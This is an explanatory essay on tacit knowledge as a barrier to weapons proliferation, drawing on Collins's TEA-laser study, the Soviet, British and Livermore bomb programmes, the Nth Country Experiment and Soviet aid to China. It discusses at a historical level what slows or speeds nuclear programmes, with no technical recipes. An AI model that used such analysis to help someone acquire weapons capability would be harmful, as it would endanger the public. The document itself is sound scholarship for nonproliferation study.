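# Tacit knowledge as a barrier to the spread of dangerous technologies

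## What tacit knowledge is and what the barrier argument claims

Tacit knowledge is knowledge of how to do something that nobody has put into words or symbols, and perhaps nobody can. Its counterpart, explicit knowledge, consists of words, formulas, drawings or code, which people can store and copy without the author's help. The distinction comes from the philosophy and sociology of science. Some scholars of weapons proliferation use it to make the barrier argument, which holds that lack of practised skill, more than lack of secret papers, has slowed the spread of nuclear and biological weapons. If the argument is correct, a stolen blueprint or a published laboratory method is less useful to a would-be weapon maker than it appears, and governments should watch the movement of trained people at least as closely as the movement of documents. The same question now arises about the training of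 large AI models, and about AI assistants that might coach a beginner through laboratory work.

### Definitions

The term goes back to Michael Polanyi, a chemist who emigrated to Britain and summed up the idea as "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Michael Dennis's article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes Polanyi's political purpose. In the 1930s and 1940s, Polanyi opposed state planning of scientific research. He reasoned that if an essential part of science is the personal skill of scientists, no ministry can own or direct that part. Writers on proliferation ask a related question about how a state acquires skill that its own people do not yet have.

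That field commonly uses the definitions from MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). As quoted in Alisa Carrigan's *Learning to build the bomb* (2007), explicit knowledge is "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols" and can therefore travel by impersonal means, such as a computer file. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". The second definition covers both tricks that nobody has bothered to write down and skills that nobody could write down, which differ greatly in how long they are likely to delay anyone.

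Readers also need tacit knowledge to use explicit knowledge. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) gives the example of school algebra. A man can sensibly report that Mr Jones taught him to solve equations in the third week of January 1947, but he cannot name the week he learned to use symbols, for instance to read a chalk x and a printed x as the same. Without that earlier ability, the rules for solving equations would have been useless to him. Similarly, a laboratory protocol that is complete for a trained microbiologist may be full of gaps for anyone else.

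### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

In a later book Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, divided the subject into relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge.

Relational tacit knowledge is know-how that people could write down but have not. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of the book, Collins calls it tacit "for no deep reason", because someone is keeping a secret or does not realise what the other person needs to hear. For example, a cook might share a recipe but forget to mention that her oven runs hot. In Carrigan's account of Iran's uranium centrifuges, a significant number of the machines became unbalanced and destroyed themselves, and the engineers at first had no idea why. They eventually found that technicians, who had not been told to wear fabric gloves, were assembling the parts with bare hands, and that traces of sweat were enough to unbalance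 a rotor turning 60,000 to 80,000 times a minute.

Somatic tacit knowledge is skill of the hands, eyes and body, gained through practice. The usual example is balancing on a bicycle, because a full explanation of the mechanics would not keep a beginner upright. Dennis gives a laboratory example from the early days of the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying DNA, when each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work.

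Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and individuals have it only by taking part in the group's life. Examples include the rules of a language, much of what a cyclist needs to know in traffic, and, in a laboratory, the judgement of whether a new instrument works at all. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins recalls that physicists who built early gravitational-wave detectors disagreed about whether the detectors worked. He says broad agreement among the specialists settles such disputes, because repeating the experiment cannot. Writers on weapons usually have a smaller group in mind, a team in which each member has only part of the know-how.

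Biosecurity writers often say "weak" instead of "relational", "personal" instead of "somatic" and "communal" instead of "collective". These terms are only loosely equivalent, particularly "personal" and "somatic", because personal know-how includes trained judgement as well as manual skill.

Most skilled work mixes all three kinds, and Collins points out that they feel the same to the person who lacks them. A builder whose apparatus does not work cannot tell whether he needs one sentence from a colleague or two years of practice. This difference matters greatly to the barrier argument, because one email can close a relational gap, while a somatic gap takes practice and a collective one takes a working team. Collins thinks that relational and somatic knowledge can in principle be made explicit, but that nobody can currently foresee how collective knowledge could be.

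### Copying the TEA laser

Collins's first evidence came from an ordinary piece of equipment, the transversely excited atmospheric-pressure carbon dioxide laser, or TEA laser, which produces strong pulses of infrared radiation. Physicists in the late 1960s wanted to run gas lasers at higher pressure to get more power, but at higher pressure the electrical discharge that energises the gas tends to collapse into an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, solved the problem by firing the discharge across the laser's axis instead of along it, in pulses too short for an arc to form. Origin first ran the laser in 1968 as classified work and announced it early in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

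In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to: a defence laboratory he called Grimbledon, a second government laboratory and five university departments. He interviewed members of all seven, and later members of the five North American laboratories through which the technique had reached Britain.

The British scientists had plenty of written information about the laser. Most first heard of it from a short note in *New Scientist* in January 1970. The first formal article came out that June, and about thirteen papers a quarter then cited it. Preprints and internal reports were also in circulation. Several groups tried to build the laser from written sources alone, but nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded. Every laboratory that learned to build a working laser had been in contact with one that already had one, through visits, telephone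 calls or a transfer of staff. Collins traced twelve such links. Four of them involved a person moving for a longer stay, and all but one relied on some connection besides the laser, such as earlier exchanges of information or a personal acquaintance. In one case, the connection was that a scientist had been best man at a wedding. In Britain most of the links ran to Grimbledon. The one Scottish university went instead to American scientists who had taken their doctorates in the same group under the same supervisor.

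Talking to a well-informed person was not enough. Respondents twice told Collins about failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser.

In the *Physics Today* interview, Collins gives an example of what visitors picked up and readers missed. In a laboratory with a working laser, a metal framework held a large, heavy capacitor close to the top electrode. A builder who had only the circuit diagram naturally stood the capacitor on the bench. This made the lead to the electrode too long and its inductance too high, so the laser did not fire. The diagram was accurate, but circuit diagrams do not show how far apart the components are.

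Visits often failed too, at least the first time, because the scientists with working lasers did not know which features mattered. One laboratory gave out equations for the curved shape of the electrodes and the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that took this seriously found the electrodes impossible to make. Another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had done so with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimates that a conversation between the British laboratories could have saved six months and £2,000.

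The universities saw each other as competitors, so that conversation did not take place. Nobody refused a visit, but some scientists answered only the questions they were asked. One told Collins that he had always told the truth, "but not the whole truth". A member of Origin said that journal articles contained enough to prove that the device had been built but never enough to let a reader build it. Part of what readers lacked was therefore information that others were keeping from them, which complicates the lesson of the study. Collins later wrote that a lot of the TEA-laser builders' tacit knowledge was relational.

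The study shows that the documents available in 1970 and 1971 were not enough, but not whether better ones would have been. Collins mentions an American university that was trying to build a laser from an unusually thorough later article, with scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. The university began by telephoning the article's authors, and Collins did not yet know the outcome. He also says that the field was new and experimental, which made it "untypically suitable" for his thesis. He does not claim that building from published sources is impossible, since a group might always reinvent the device. Grimbledon and a French laboratory had come within six months of Origin in building the more advanced version.

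### The cyclotron

The cyclotron of the 1930s spread in much the same way, on a larger scale. It accelerates charged particles along a spiral path between the poles of a magnet, giving them a small push at each half-turn. Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley had a small one working by January 1931 and published many papers about it. The principle is simple, but running a machine was a craft. Berkeley Lab's *The Headmaster and His School* describes staff adjusting the magnetic field by trial and error and spending hours, sometimes days, looking for leaks in the sealing wax that held the vacuum. Berkeley Lab's *The First Successful Cyclotron* (2001) quotes the historians Heilbron and Seidel, who judged a week of hard work on a Berkeley machine to be worth six months with its blueprints.

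By 1939 almost every cyclotron laboratory had a direct tie to Lawrence's at Berkeley. Lawrence's student Stanley Livingston built cyclotrons at Cornell and MIT, and British physicists who had visited Berkeley built them at Cambridge, Liverpool and Birmingham. Even Merle Tuve, whom Dennis ranks among the outstanding experimental nuclear physicists of the decade, brought in a Berkeley graduate when he wanted a cyclotron in Washington. Japanese physicists reproduced everything they had seen at Berkeley, including the makeshift repairs, which is sensible for anyone who cannot tell which details are essential.

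Those ties do not prove that the help was necessary, because Berkeley welcomed visitors and physicists usually take help when they can get it. The closest thing to a test is the case of Frédéric Joliot in Paris, who tried to build his machine alone. He got the magnet design wrong and needed help from Berkeley before the machine would run. Joliot shared a Nobel prize for work in the same branch of physics around that time, so he hardly lacked general ability.

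### The argument in premises

MacKenzie and Spinardi applied this idea to nuclear weapons. They describe tacit knowledge as "embodied in people rather than words, equations, or diagrams" and argue that it is crucial to weapons development. In The Independent, they recalled that the Manhattan Project's physicists had badly underestimated the engineering involved. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them doing engineering work.

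In its general form the barrier argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Making the technology requires tacit knowledge.
2. Such knowledge moves mainly when people work alongside those who have it. Otherwise the maker has to rebuild it by trial and error.
3. The would-be maker lacks that contact.
4. Documents alone will therefore leave the maker slow or unsuccessful.

The first premise is the easiest to accept for any new and complicated apparatus, though how much it matters depends on who is building. Dennis notes that newcomers to bomb-making still need both skill and book knowledge in older fields such as metallurgy and detonation. A country with experienced metallurgists has less to learn. Similarly, Collins found that the number of visits a laboratory needed when building a laser depended partly on the expertise it already had.

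The second premise leaves room for people to acquire tacit knowledge by trial and error. Iran's engineers had no one to tell them about the gloves, and they worked it out themselves after wrecking some centrifuges and losing, in Carrigan's estimate, probably some weeks. Trial and error is feasible when failures are visible and frequent and waste little. It is much less feasible when each attempt uses up scarce material or when the maker cannot tell a near miss from a complete failure.

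The third premise has to be checked for each maker, and it is often false for states. Carrigan finds that almost every successful nuclear state sent some of its first generation of scientists abroad for training, frequently under a civilian energy programme, and then brought them home. Five South African laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. The premise fits better for groups that have no legitimate reason to send people for training.

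The phrase "slow or unsuccessful" in the conclusion covers two claims. The strong version is that missing tacit knowledge stops a programme, and the weak version is that it makes a programme slower, more expensive and more likely to fail. Dennis supports the weak version for nuclear weapons. His "probable answer" is that a lack of tacit knowledge will not stop an illicit programme, but is likely to make it fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer. He calls this lack a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. Even MacKenzie and Spinardi, who write of the "uninvention" of nuclear weapons, say that this could happen only in a qualified sense. They argue that if a generation passed without weapon designers training successors, a later programme would still be possible but would resemble reinvention more than copying.

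The laser and the cyclotron support the weak version better than the strong one, but the weak version is harder to test. One programme that succeeded from documents alone would refute the strong version for that technology. Confirming the weak version requires estimating how fast the same programme would have gone with an experienced adviser present. The weak version still matters. Dennis values delay because it gives diplomacy and economic pressure time to work. For a group that has little money or is sought by the police, a long enough delay may have the same effect as stopping it completely.

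### Other reasons why a programme fails

A failed programme is evidence for the barrier argument only if missing skill explains the failure better than other shortages do. Dennis's admittedly incomplete list of what a nuclear programme needs includes enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, computing power, money, and institutions able to run a large construction project. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023), an article on how to dismantle a weapons complex permanently, also lists the erosion of tacit knowledge separately from the loss of materials and institutions.

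Secrets are the hardest of these to separate from skill, since Collins counts some kept secrets as relational tacit knowledge. A workable test is whether an existing document would have solved the problem. A classified drawing is explicit knowledge, and a spy who copies it has all the information in it. A trick that technicians keep to themselves and have never written down is tacit, and stealing documents would not reveal it.

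A shortage of materials can delay even the most skilled makers. In 1945 the United States had enough uranium-235 for only one bomb of the type it dropped on Hiroshima. Its designers knew how to build another, but by Dennis's account the country could not have had enough uranium-235 for it before January 1946.

Poor management may also explain why a programme struggles. The American government's first uranium committee accomplished little, and serious work began only in June 1940, when Vannevar Bush's National Defense Research Committee was formed. The Army later gave the project to General Leslie Groves, who had built the Pentagon, and Dennis credits much of its success to that choice. Management is hard to separate cleanly from tacit knowledge, because people also learn to run large technical projects by doing it. But the two problems are different, since a foreign adviser would help scientists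 who have never handled the material but not competent scientists whose ministers keep changing the plan.

The most useful cases for the barrier argument are those where the maker had the design, the parts and the money but still failed. In one small case, a British group told Collins that it had built what looked to its members like an exact copy of a TEA laser that worked elsewhere. The copy did not work, they could not explain why, and they gave up.

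## How the Soviet Union, Britain and a second American laboratory built their first bombs

In the decade after the Manhattan Project, three groups set out to build nuclear weapons with much better information than the project had started with. The Soviet Union had a spy's description of the American plutonium bomb, Britain had scientists who had helped to build it, and a new American laboratory at Livermore, California, could read Los Alamos's files. All three still had to do a great deal for themselves. These cases provide much of the evidence in MacKenzie and Spinardi's 1995 study, which also draws on the wartime history of Los Alamos and on interviews with later weapon designers. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996) reprints the study with light edits.

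### What Los Alamos expected and what proved hard

Eugene Wigner had reasons to think the new laboratory's task would be easy. By April 1943, when the theorist Robert Serber gave five introductory lectures to the first recruits, physicists already had the basic idea of the bomb and most of the nuclear physics behind it. From their theory they correctly calculated that a fission weapon could be at least a thousand times as powerful as a chemical one, although a Harvard chemist had argued that it would be only a tenth as effective. Producing the fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction, would be a huge industrial job, but other sites were to do that.

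The early staffing plans were small because little work seemed to remain. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, thought that three experienced theorists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. That autumn a colleague drew up a plan for 18 scientists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later Los Alamos had a technical staff of about 3,000.

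The physicists had assumed that the armed forces could supply one important component more or less ready-made, but nobody made anything suitable. In the first half of 1944 they learned that plutonium from reactors behaved differently from the tiny samples they had studied, and in July they abandoned the weapon they had planned for it. The alternative required the physics of fluids, which they knew less well, and their early work on it was too formal and mathematical. They gained much of their physical understanding from talking to Geoffrey Taylor, a very experienced British specialist who had joined them. To handle specks of plutonium, the laboratory hired an entomologist and other biologists who were used to working with small samples.

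Only part of this was tacit knowledge. The surprise about plutonium came from a missing fact, which anyone could write down once somebody had measured it. MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that some of what the physicists lacked may have been explicit knowledge that metallurgists and engineers already had. They think the historical evidence suggests otherwise, but they call this conclusion tentative because historians had not been looking for the answer. Taylor and the entomologist are better evidence for their case, because both times the laboratory needed a person's experience and could not have got the same help from a report.

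### The Soviet Union

In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British mission at Los Alamos, passed the Soviet Union a package about the bomb that the Americans were about to test. It contained a sketch, measurements and a detailed description, according to Mackenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* Later that year the papers reached Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, and a few trusted colleagues. They had already started on their own design but decided that copying the American one would be safer. No Soviet scientist had worked on the Manhattan Project, and nobody from the project joined the Soviet effort, so the case is close to a test of how much scientists can learn from documents alone.

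The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. The work had taken four years, slightly longer than the original project, although Stalin had given it top priority. Khariton later said that Fuchs's information had not much reduced the volume of experimental work, and that his people "had to do all the same calculations and experiments". When he asked for 70 staff for the first design centre, officials asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. The scientists knew little about industrial production. In 1948 an experienced mechanical engineer, General N. L. Dukhov, took charge of the engineering, and another senior engineer took over the electrical work. Participants recalled that the finished device differed only slightly from the American one.

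The papers did save some effort. Together with the Smyth Report, the official history that the American government published in 1945, they gave the Soviet team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once and to concentrate on plutonium first. It is hard to say how much of the four years was due to missing skill, because the country also had to create an entire atomic industry after a devastating war. The repeated calculations do not prove that the papers were inadequate, since a team working from stolen papers has good reason to check every number in them. The production troubles are stronger evidence of missing skill, because the Soviet engineers had a description of the finished object and still had to learn how to make it.

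### Britain

Britain, unlike the Soviet Union, had Los Alamos veterans to draw on. More than twenty members of the British mission had worked there, several in central roles. The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended the collaboration, and the British had agreed to leave their written records behind. When Britain started its own project in 1947, the veterans helped to write a manual from memory, in the hope of avoiding "all the laborious Los Alamos work". Fuchs was especially useful because his spying had left him with an outstanding memory of what the laboratory had done and, unlike his colleagues, he had taken papers with him.

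The veterans could clearly explain the principle of the bomb and list its components, but they were much less sure how to make them. None of them had seen every part of the laboratory's work, and MacKenzie and Spinardi quote a description of the mission members' knowledge of plutonium metallurgy as "sketchy". The project had to repeat experiments because the numerical results were in America. It also had to invent some manufacturing techniques, which the women on the production line practised until they had perfected them. In November 1944 planners had expected a postwar atomic research establishment to need fewer than 400 people, including those working on reactors. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them on weapons.

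Britain tested its bomb in October 1952, five years after starting. It had twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, while the Soviet Union had none and took a year less. This counts against the view that a few experienced people are enough to carry a technology from one place to another. One explanation is that the know-how was largely collective. Los Alamos had divided the work among thousands of people, so the twenty could bring home only the parts they had seen. But Britain also had less money to spend on fissile material than the United States, and other government bodies were slow to release skilled staff to the project.

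The British bomb was not an exact copy either. The Americans had assembled the Nagasaki bomb on the ground, but the British thought it unsafe for an aircraft to take off with a complete weapon. Partly for that reason, William Penney, who led the project, changed the design in September 1950. The team changed it again in 1951. Some of the reinvention would therefore have been necessary even if the veterans had remembered everything.

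### Livermore

The Livermore laboratory opened in September 1952 as a rival to Los Alamos. Its core was about forty people from the University of California at Berkeley, around twenty of whom had only recently finished their doctorates. Few of the staff had designed a nuclear weapon. Edward Teller, the founder, had spent the war mainly on research into the hydrogen bomb and had done little practical design work on fission bombs.

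Livermore staff with the right clearance could see all the drawings and data Los Alamos had produced. The laboratory could also draw on the American stock of fissile material, so its timetable reflects weapon design much more directly than the Soviet or British one does. But it lacked easy contact with experienced colleagues. Los Alamos gave some technical help and behaved correctly, but its staff resented Teller's criticism of them and felt they had not received due credit for the first hydrogen bomb test.

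Livermore's first two tests, on 31 March and 11 April 1953, failed. The first explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. A hydrogen bomb test in April 1954 produced less than a tenth of the expected energy. The laboratory's first success came in March 1955, two and a half years after it opened.

Livermore was not trying to copy an existing weapon. It had deliberately chosen designs and materials that Los Alamos had not used, apparently in the hope of making smaller weapons. This weakens the case as an example of how hard it is for competent people to build a weapon even when they can read all the classified documents. Dennis, in *The Less Apparent Component*, treats it as an excellent example, though he partly acknowledges this weakness. A more experienced team might have seen that the ideas were poor, or it might have tried them and failed as well. The case would be much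 better evidence of how hard copying is if Livermore had first tried to reproduce a standard Los Alamos weapon.

The foreign programmes also had a better record than Livermore with their first tests, all of which seem to have worked. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that this counts against a strong version of the view that nuclear weapons design is local knowledge. They suggest, as a partial explanation, that a programme that has spent years and much of its budget on a small amount of fissile material will prepare very carefully before using it, and that Livermore was under less pressure to do so.

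### Comparing the timetables

The table gives the study's chronology for the early programmes and adds Livermore. "Contact" means significant personal contact with a team that had already designed a working weapon.

| Programme | Work began | First successful test | Contact | Tried to copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942 | 1945 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | No | Yes |
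| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Yes | Yes |
| Livermore | 1952 | 1955 | Some | No |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | No | No |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | No | No |

Every foreign programme in the table took longer than the Manhattan Project, although each knew from the start that a bomb was possible. If documents and published physics were enough, the later programmes might be expected to have been faster. But MacKenzie and Spinardi decline to estimate how long the design work took. Money and urgency varied, and the foreign programmes were producing their fissile material while they designed the bomb. China's programme, which took nine years, lost Soviet technical help in 1960.

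Pakistan might be a better case for separating a lack of skill from a lack of fissile material. American officials have said that China gave it the detailed design of a successfully tested bomb, and that the Pakistanis still needed several years to master part of it. One official reportedly remarked that having a cookbook does not mean the first cake will be a success. Dennis adds that, "if news reports are trustworthy", China also supplied enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. If both reports are accurate, Pakistan had the design and the material for a first weapon, which makes a lack of practical skill a more likely cause of the delay. The evidence is thin, though, and one of MacKenzie and Spinardi's informants questioned the account of the Pakistani programme.

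Repeating other people's work takes time and can also expose a secret programme. Carrigan notes that tacit knowledge can help to keep a programme secret, because people who already have it need fewer experiments and less material. A country that has to relearn everything needs more staff, purchases and trials, which gives foreign intelligence agencies more to notice.

### The Nth Country Experiment

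In 1964 Livermore began a test that seems to be evidence against a tacit knowledge barrier. Four countries had the bomb, China was about to become the fifth, and Pentagon officials wanted to know how easily an "nth" country could follow. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) describes how the laboratory recruited three young physicists because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, and asked them to produce a credible design from unclassified sources.

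The three began in a university library, where they found much useful material in publications from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme for spreading civilian nuclear technology. To run a test, they gave a detailed written description of it to an intermediary. Weapon designers whose names they never learned then calculated the result and sent it back. In 1967, after about three years of part-time work, they submitted a design. While they waited to hear back, the Pentagon sent them to brief officials at a series of agencies and laboratories. After the last briefing, a Livermore designer told them that their bomb, if built, would have produced an explosion of the same order as the one at Hiroshima.

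Nobody built the three physicists' design, so the experiment covers only the step that Wigner had thought would be easy. It suggests that by the 1960s he was not far wrong. It leaves out producing the fissile material, shaping it, manufacturing the other parts to the necessary quality and assembling a working device, which is where the Soviet and British programmes had much of their trouble. The British veterans of 1947 were better placed than the three physicists were at the end of their project, because they knew the principle and components of a bomb that had already exploded, but Britain still needed five years to build its own.

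The three also had help that a small country would not have. Each time they asked for a test, experienced designers told them what would have happened. A real programme would have had to build the apparatus, run the trial and work out whether a bad result came from the idea or from poor workmanship. The final verdict on their design was also a prediction, and Livermore's designers had presumably expected the devices that failed in 1953 to work.

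Nautilus concludes that the limiting factor was access to plutonium and uranium, not scientific know-how. The evidence supports this well for design on paper, and it weakens any version of the barrier argument in which outsiders need an apprenticeship to work out even a plausible design. It does not show that a group with a design and the material would find it straightforward to build a bomb, since nobody asked the three physicists to make anything out of plutonium.

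### What experienced designers know

If beginners can produce a credible design, what do experienced designers have that beginners lack? MacKenzie and Spinardi in effect put this question to nearly fifty current and retired staff of the weapons laboratories, mostly between 1989 and 1991. The two researchers had no security clearance and discussed only unclassified matters, so they asked how people designed weapons, not what the weapons contained.

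The designers relied heavily on computer programs, which they called codes, of between 100,000 and a million lines, but they did not fully trust them. The codes left out parts of the physics, and the laboratories adjusted them to fit the results of past tests. Even then, one designer thought a prediction "pretty good" if the measured energy came within 25 per cent of it. So designers also used what they called judgment, a feel for which parts of a code to believe and for how age, temperature or a change in manufacture would affect a weapon. One of them had tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook but gave up because it was "too dynamic".

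Manufacturing also needed judgment. Parts picked up small scratches during production, and discarding or fully testing every scratched part would have cost far too much. The factories instead reported the damage to the laboratories, where designers decided whether it mattered. In the late 1980s Livermore handled 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each weapon system.

New designers learned by working beside senior ones, who reviewed their proposals, often harshly. One interviewee said a newcomer with a suitable background in physics needed five years to become useful, and another said it took ten years to really train one. Two interviewees put the number of good designers in the United States at about fifty in the late 1980s, down from a maximum of eighty around 1976. Another counted about seventy across the two laboratories in the late 1980s. Dennis, who draws on this research, gives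 the figure of fifty for the height of the Cold War, but the interviewees gave it for the late 1980s. All these numbers are insiders' estimates, and they depend on who counts as a good designer.

One reason to be cautious about this testimony is that many designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, so it suited them to say that computers could not replace tests and experienced people. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. The laboratories' computer specialists also did not claim that their programs were sufficient, although they might have been expected to. Another reason is that the sample was not representative, since MacKenzie and Spinardi found people through other interviewees and spoke mostly to senior staff.

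A bigger problem for the barrier argument is that nearly all of these designers had worked on advanced weapons, which the laboratories had made as light and compact as possible, leaving little margin for error. One interviewee said that much of the physics in more basic weapons is "quite forgiving". A country building its first bomb may need much less judgment than the interviews suggest.

### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

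MacKenzie and Spinardi make a qualified case that nuclear weapons could be uninvented, contrary to the usual view that disarmament can never be complete because nobody can forget how to make the bomb. They accept that the textbooks and the published physics will survive, but think practical skill might be lost if the world stopped designing and producing nuclear weapons for, say, two generations.

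They give three reasons not to overstate the claim. Later builders would know that a bomb is possible, which helps a lot when early attempts fail. The British test of 1952 encouraged France for this reason. Some of the skill also exists outside weapons programmes, in civilian nuclear power and in work with conventional explosives. Finally, nobody can rule out a simpler route to a crude weapon. The former Los Alamos designer Theodore Taylor argued in the 1970s that a small group with enough fissile material could build one. He later put his name to a more cautious assessment, which put more emphasis on the need for people with hands-on experience in several fields.

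The Soviet case also suggests that "uninvention" is too strong a word for the loss of tacit knowledge, since a determined government might recover it within a decade. Khariton's team had no experienced weapon designers and worked in a country that had just been through a ruinous war, yet it produced a bomb in four years. A future state would have the same kind of documents, far better computers and probably a civilian nuclear industry.

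MacKenzie and Spinardi's more modest claim holds up better. They compare tacit knowledge to friction, which makes an unstable situation a little steadier by slowing things down. After disarmament, a delay of several years could be enough for other countries to detect a new programme and respond. As evidence that concealment is difficult, they cite South Africa's bomb programme, which was small and covert and took some short cuts. American intelligence still followed it in reasonable detail.

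The same skill could fade in countries that keep their weapons but stop testing them. The nuclear powers voluntarily paused testing for about three years from 1958. Older staff at the American laboratories remembered that, as senior people left, their younger colleagues came to believe the computer codes completely. When testing resumed, one explosion showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated the effects of ageing, which cast doubt on many weapons already in the stockpile. In 1993 Los Alamos brought together 22 leading current and former staff to discuss its future. One of them said the "scary part" of a permanent test ban was that plenty of people would be willing to certify untested weapons.

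## Soviet help to China's nuclear programme and its withdrawal in 1960

China's first bomb comes closer than any other case to a natural experiment on the barrier argument, in which an event removes one cause and historians can see what follows. In the second half of the 1950s, the Soviet Union gave the Chinese programme teachers, documents and equipment. It withdrew the teachers in the summer of 1960. China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964, a little over four years after the last of them had left. Historians can draw opposite conclusions about how much the teachers mattered, depending on whether they stress the delay or the success.

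### From the agreement to the recall

*Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) reconstructs Soviet policy from Chinese and Russian archives. In October 1954 Mao Zedong told the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that he was interested in nuclear weapons. Khrushchev tried to talk him out of it and offered a small research reactor. In 1957, after rivals had tried to remove him, Khrushchev needed Mao's political support and offered much more. Under an agreement of 15 October 1957, the Soviet Union promised equipment for a uranium enrichment plant, the uranium gas needed to start it, and a "teaching model" of an atomic bomb with blueprints. A second agreement, in September 1958, set 1959 or 1960 as the date for finishing the projects.

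By then relations were getting worse. In the summer of 1958 China had shelled Jinmen, an island held by Taiwan, without consulting Moscow, and Khrushchev began to regret the agreement. According to a Russian account, the teaching model and its papers sat under guard in sealed railway wagons for about half a year while officials waited for an order to send them. On 20 June 1959 the Soviet party leadership approved a letter suspending the delivery, on the grounds that going ahead might wreck the test-ban talks in Geneva. China later code-named its first bomb 596, after the year and month of the refusal.

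The recall took about three months. In June 1960 the Soviet experts at the Institute of Atomic Energy in Beijing received orders to leave. On 8 July five specialists supervising the installation of equipment at the Lanzhou enrichment plant left China, and by 23 August every Soviet expert in the nuclear industry had gone.

The Chinese had some warning that Soviet help would end. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who ran the advanced weapons programmes, thought the Soviet attitude had changed in the second half of 1958. In July 1959 the premier, Zhou Enlai, told the nuclear ministry that China would do the work itself and planned to take eight years. Chinese managers therefore had a year to learn what they could from advisers they expected to lose.

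### What China had received

Estimates of the number of Soviet nuclear advisers in China run from 233 to more than 1,000, partly because they count different things. The lowest covers experts who worked on the initial design and construction of nuclear plants between July 1955 and the end of 1959. A Russian source gives 640 for the whole nuclear programme. Yuan Chenglong, a former vice-minister of the nuclear ministry, remembered more than 1,000 in his ministry alone. Moscow also withdrew experts who taught missile troops or worked in other fields, so a total for all Soviet experts in China would overstate the number of nuclear advisers.

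The advisers left trained people behind. About 260 Chinese received training in nuclear engineering and design, some of them in the Soviet Union. Others did research at the communist countries' joint nuclear institute in Dubna, near Moscow. Shen and Xia also report that the Institute of Physics in Beijing grew from about 60 nuclear physicists to 6,000 in the two and a half years that the Soviet scientist Evgeny Vorobyev spent there. Most of the 6,000 must therefore have been beginners.

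Some of China's senior scientists had learned their physics outside the Soviet Union, so China kept their skills when the Soviet advisers left. Qian Sanqiang, who headed the institute, had studied for over a decade in Paris under Frédéric and Irène Joliot-Curie, according to the Nuclear Museum. Wang Ganchang, who led the experimental work on the bomb, had taken his doctorate in Berlin in 1934 under Lise Meitner, as the former Los Alamos director Hecker (2026) notes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*. Wang spent more than three years at Dubna, but he was already an accomplished physicist when he arrived.

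Soviet weapon scientists also lectured in China on the general physics of a bomb, its explosive charge and its automatic equipment. On orders from Moscow, they kept to a Soviet design from 1951, and each discussed only the part he had been responsible for. Soviet leaders rejected a proposal to share a more advanced bomb. The lecturers later said that, within those limits, the Chinese had got everything they wanted. According to a 1957 report to the Soviet party leadership, some other Soviet teachers had never learned what they were allowed to disclose, so they repeated what the Chinese already knew from newspapers.

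These lectures bear on whether MacKenzie and Spinardi were right to list China among the programmes that had no significant personal contact with designers of a working weapon. One of the lecturers, Evgeny Negin, was a senior designer at Arzamas-16, the Soviet counterpart of Los Alamos. A few lectures are far less than an apprenticeship, but the Chinese could ask questions of a man who had built bombs, which Khariton's team could not do in the 1940s.

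China's nuclear facilities were at very different stages of completion when the Soviet advisers left. A research reactor and a cyclotron had been running since 1958. Of the 30 industrial projects that the Soviet Union had agreed to support, only nine were complete in September 1960, and another nine shut down for lack of Soviet equipment and materials. NSI (2021), an American research company, confirms that the building for the enrichment plant at Lanzhou was complete and largely equipped when the advisers left. But at the site of the plutonium reactor, builders had done little more than dig the foundations and pour the concrete base.

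The Soviet Union never delivered the teaching model, its blueprints or the uranium gas needed to start the Lanzhou plant. It also withheld some important components. According to a study by Liu Yanqiong and Liu Jifeng that Shen and Xia cite, it kept back its advanced technology for the diffusion barrier, the porous membrane that separates the two kinds of uranium. The departing experts took important papers with them, although some quietly left documents with their Chinese colleagues.

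### How Chinese teams filled the gaps

The most detailed account of the next four years is an official Chinese history from 1987, available in English in the Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Selections From 'China Today'* (1988). It is celebratory and describes people overcoming nearly every obstacle, so it is more reliable on what went wrong than on how easily they fixed it. The table compares the main lines of work.

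| Work | State in August 1960 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Enriching uranium at Lanzhou | Building finished, most equipment delivered, some components missing | First highly enriched uranium on 14 January 1964 |
| Uranium gas to feed the plant | No Soviet supply | Small-scale Chinese production from December 1960 |
| Bomb design | Lectures on a 1951 bomb, no model or blueprints | Main principles understood by the end of 1962 |
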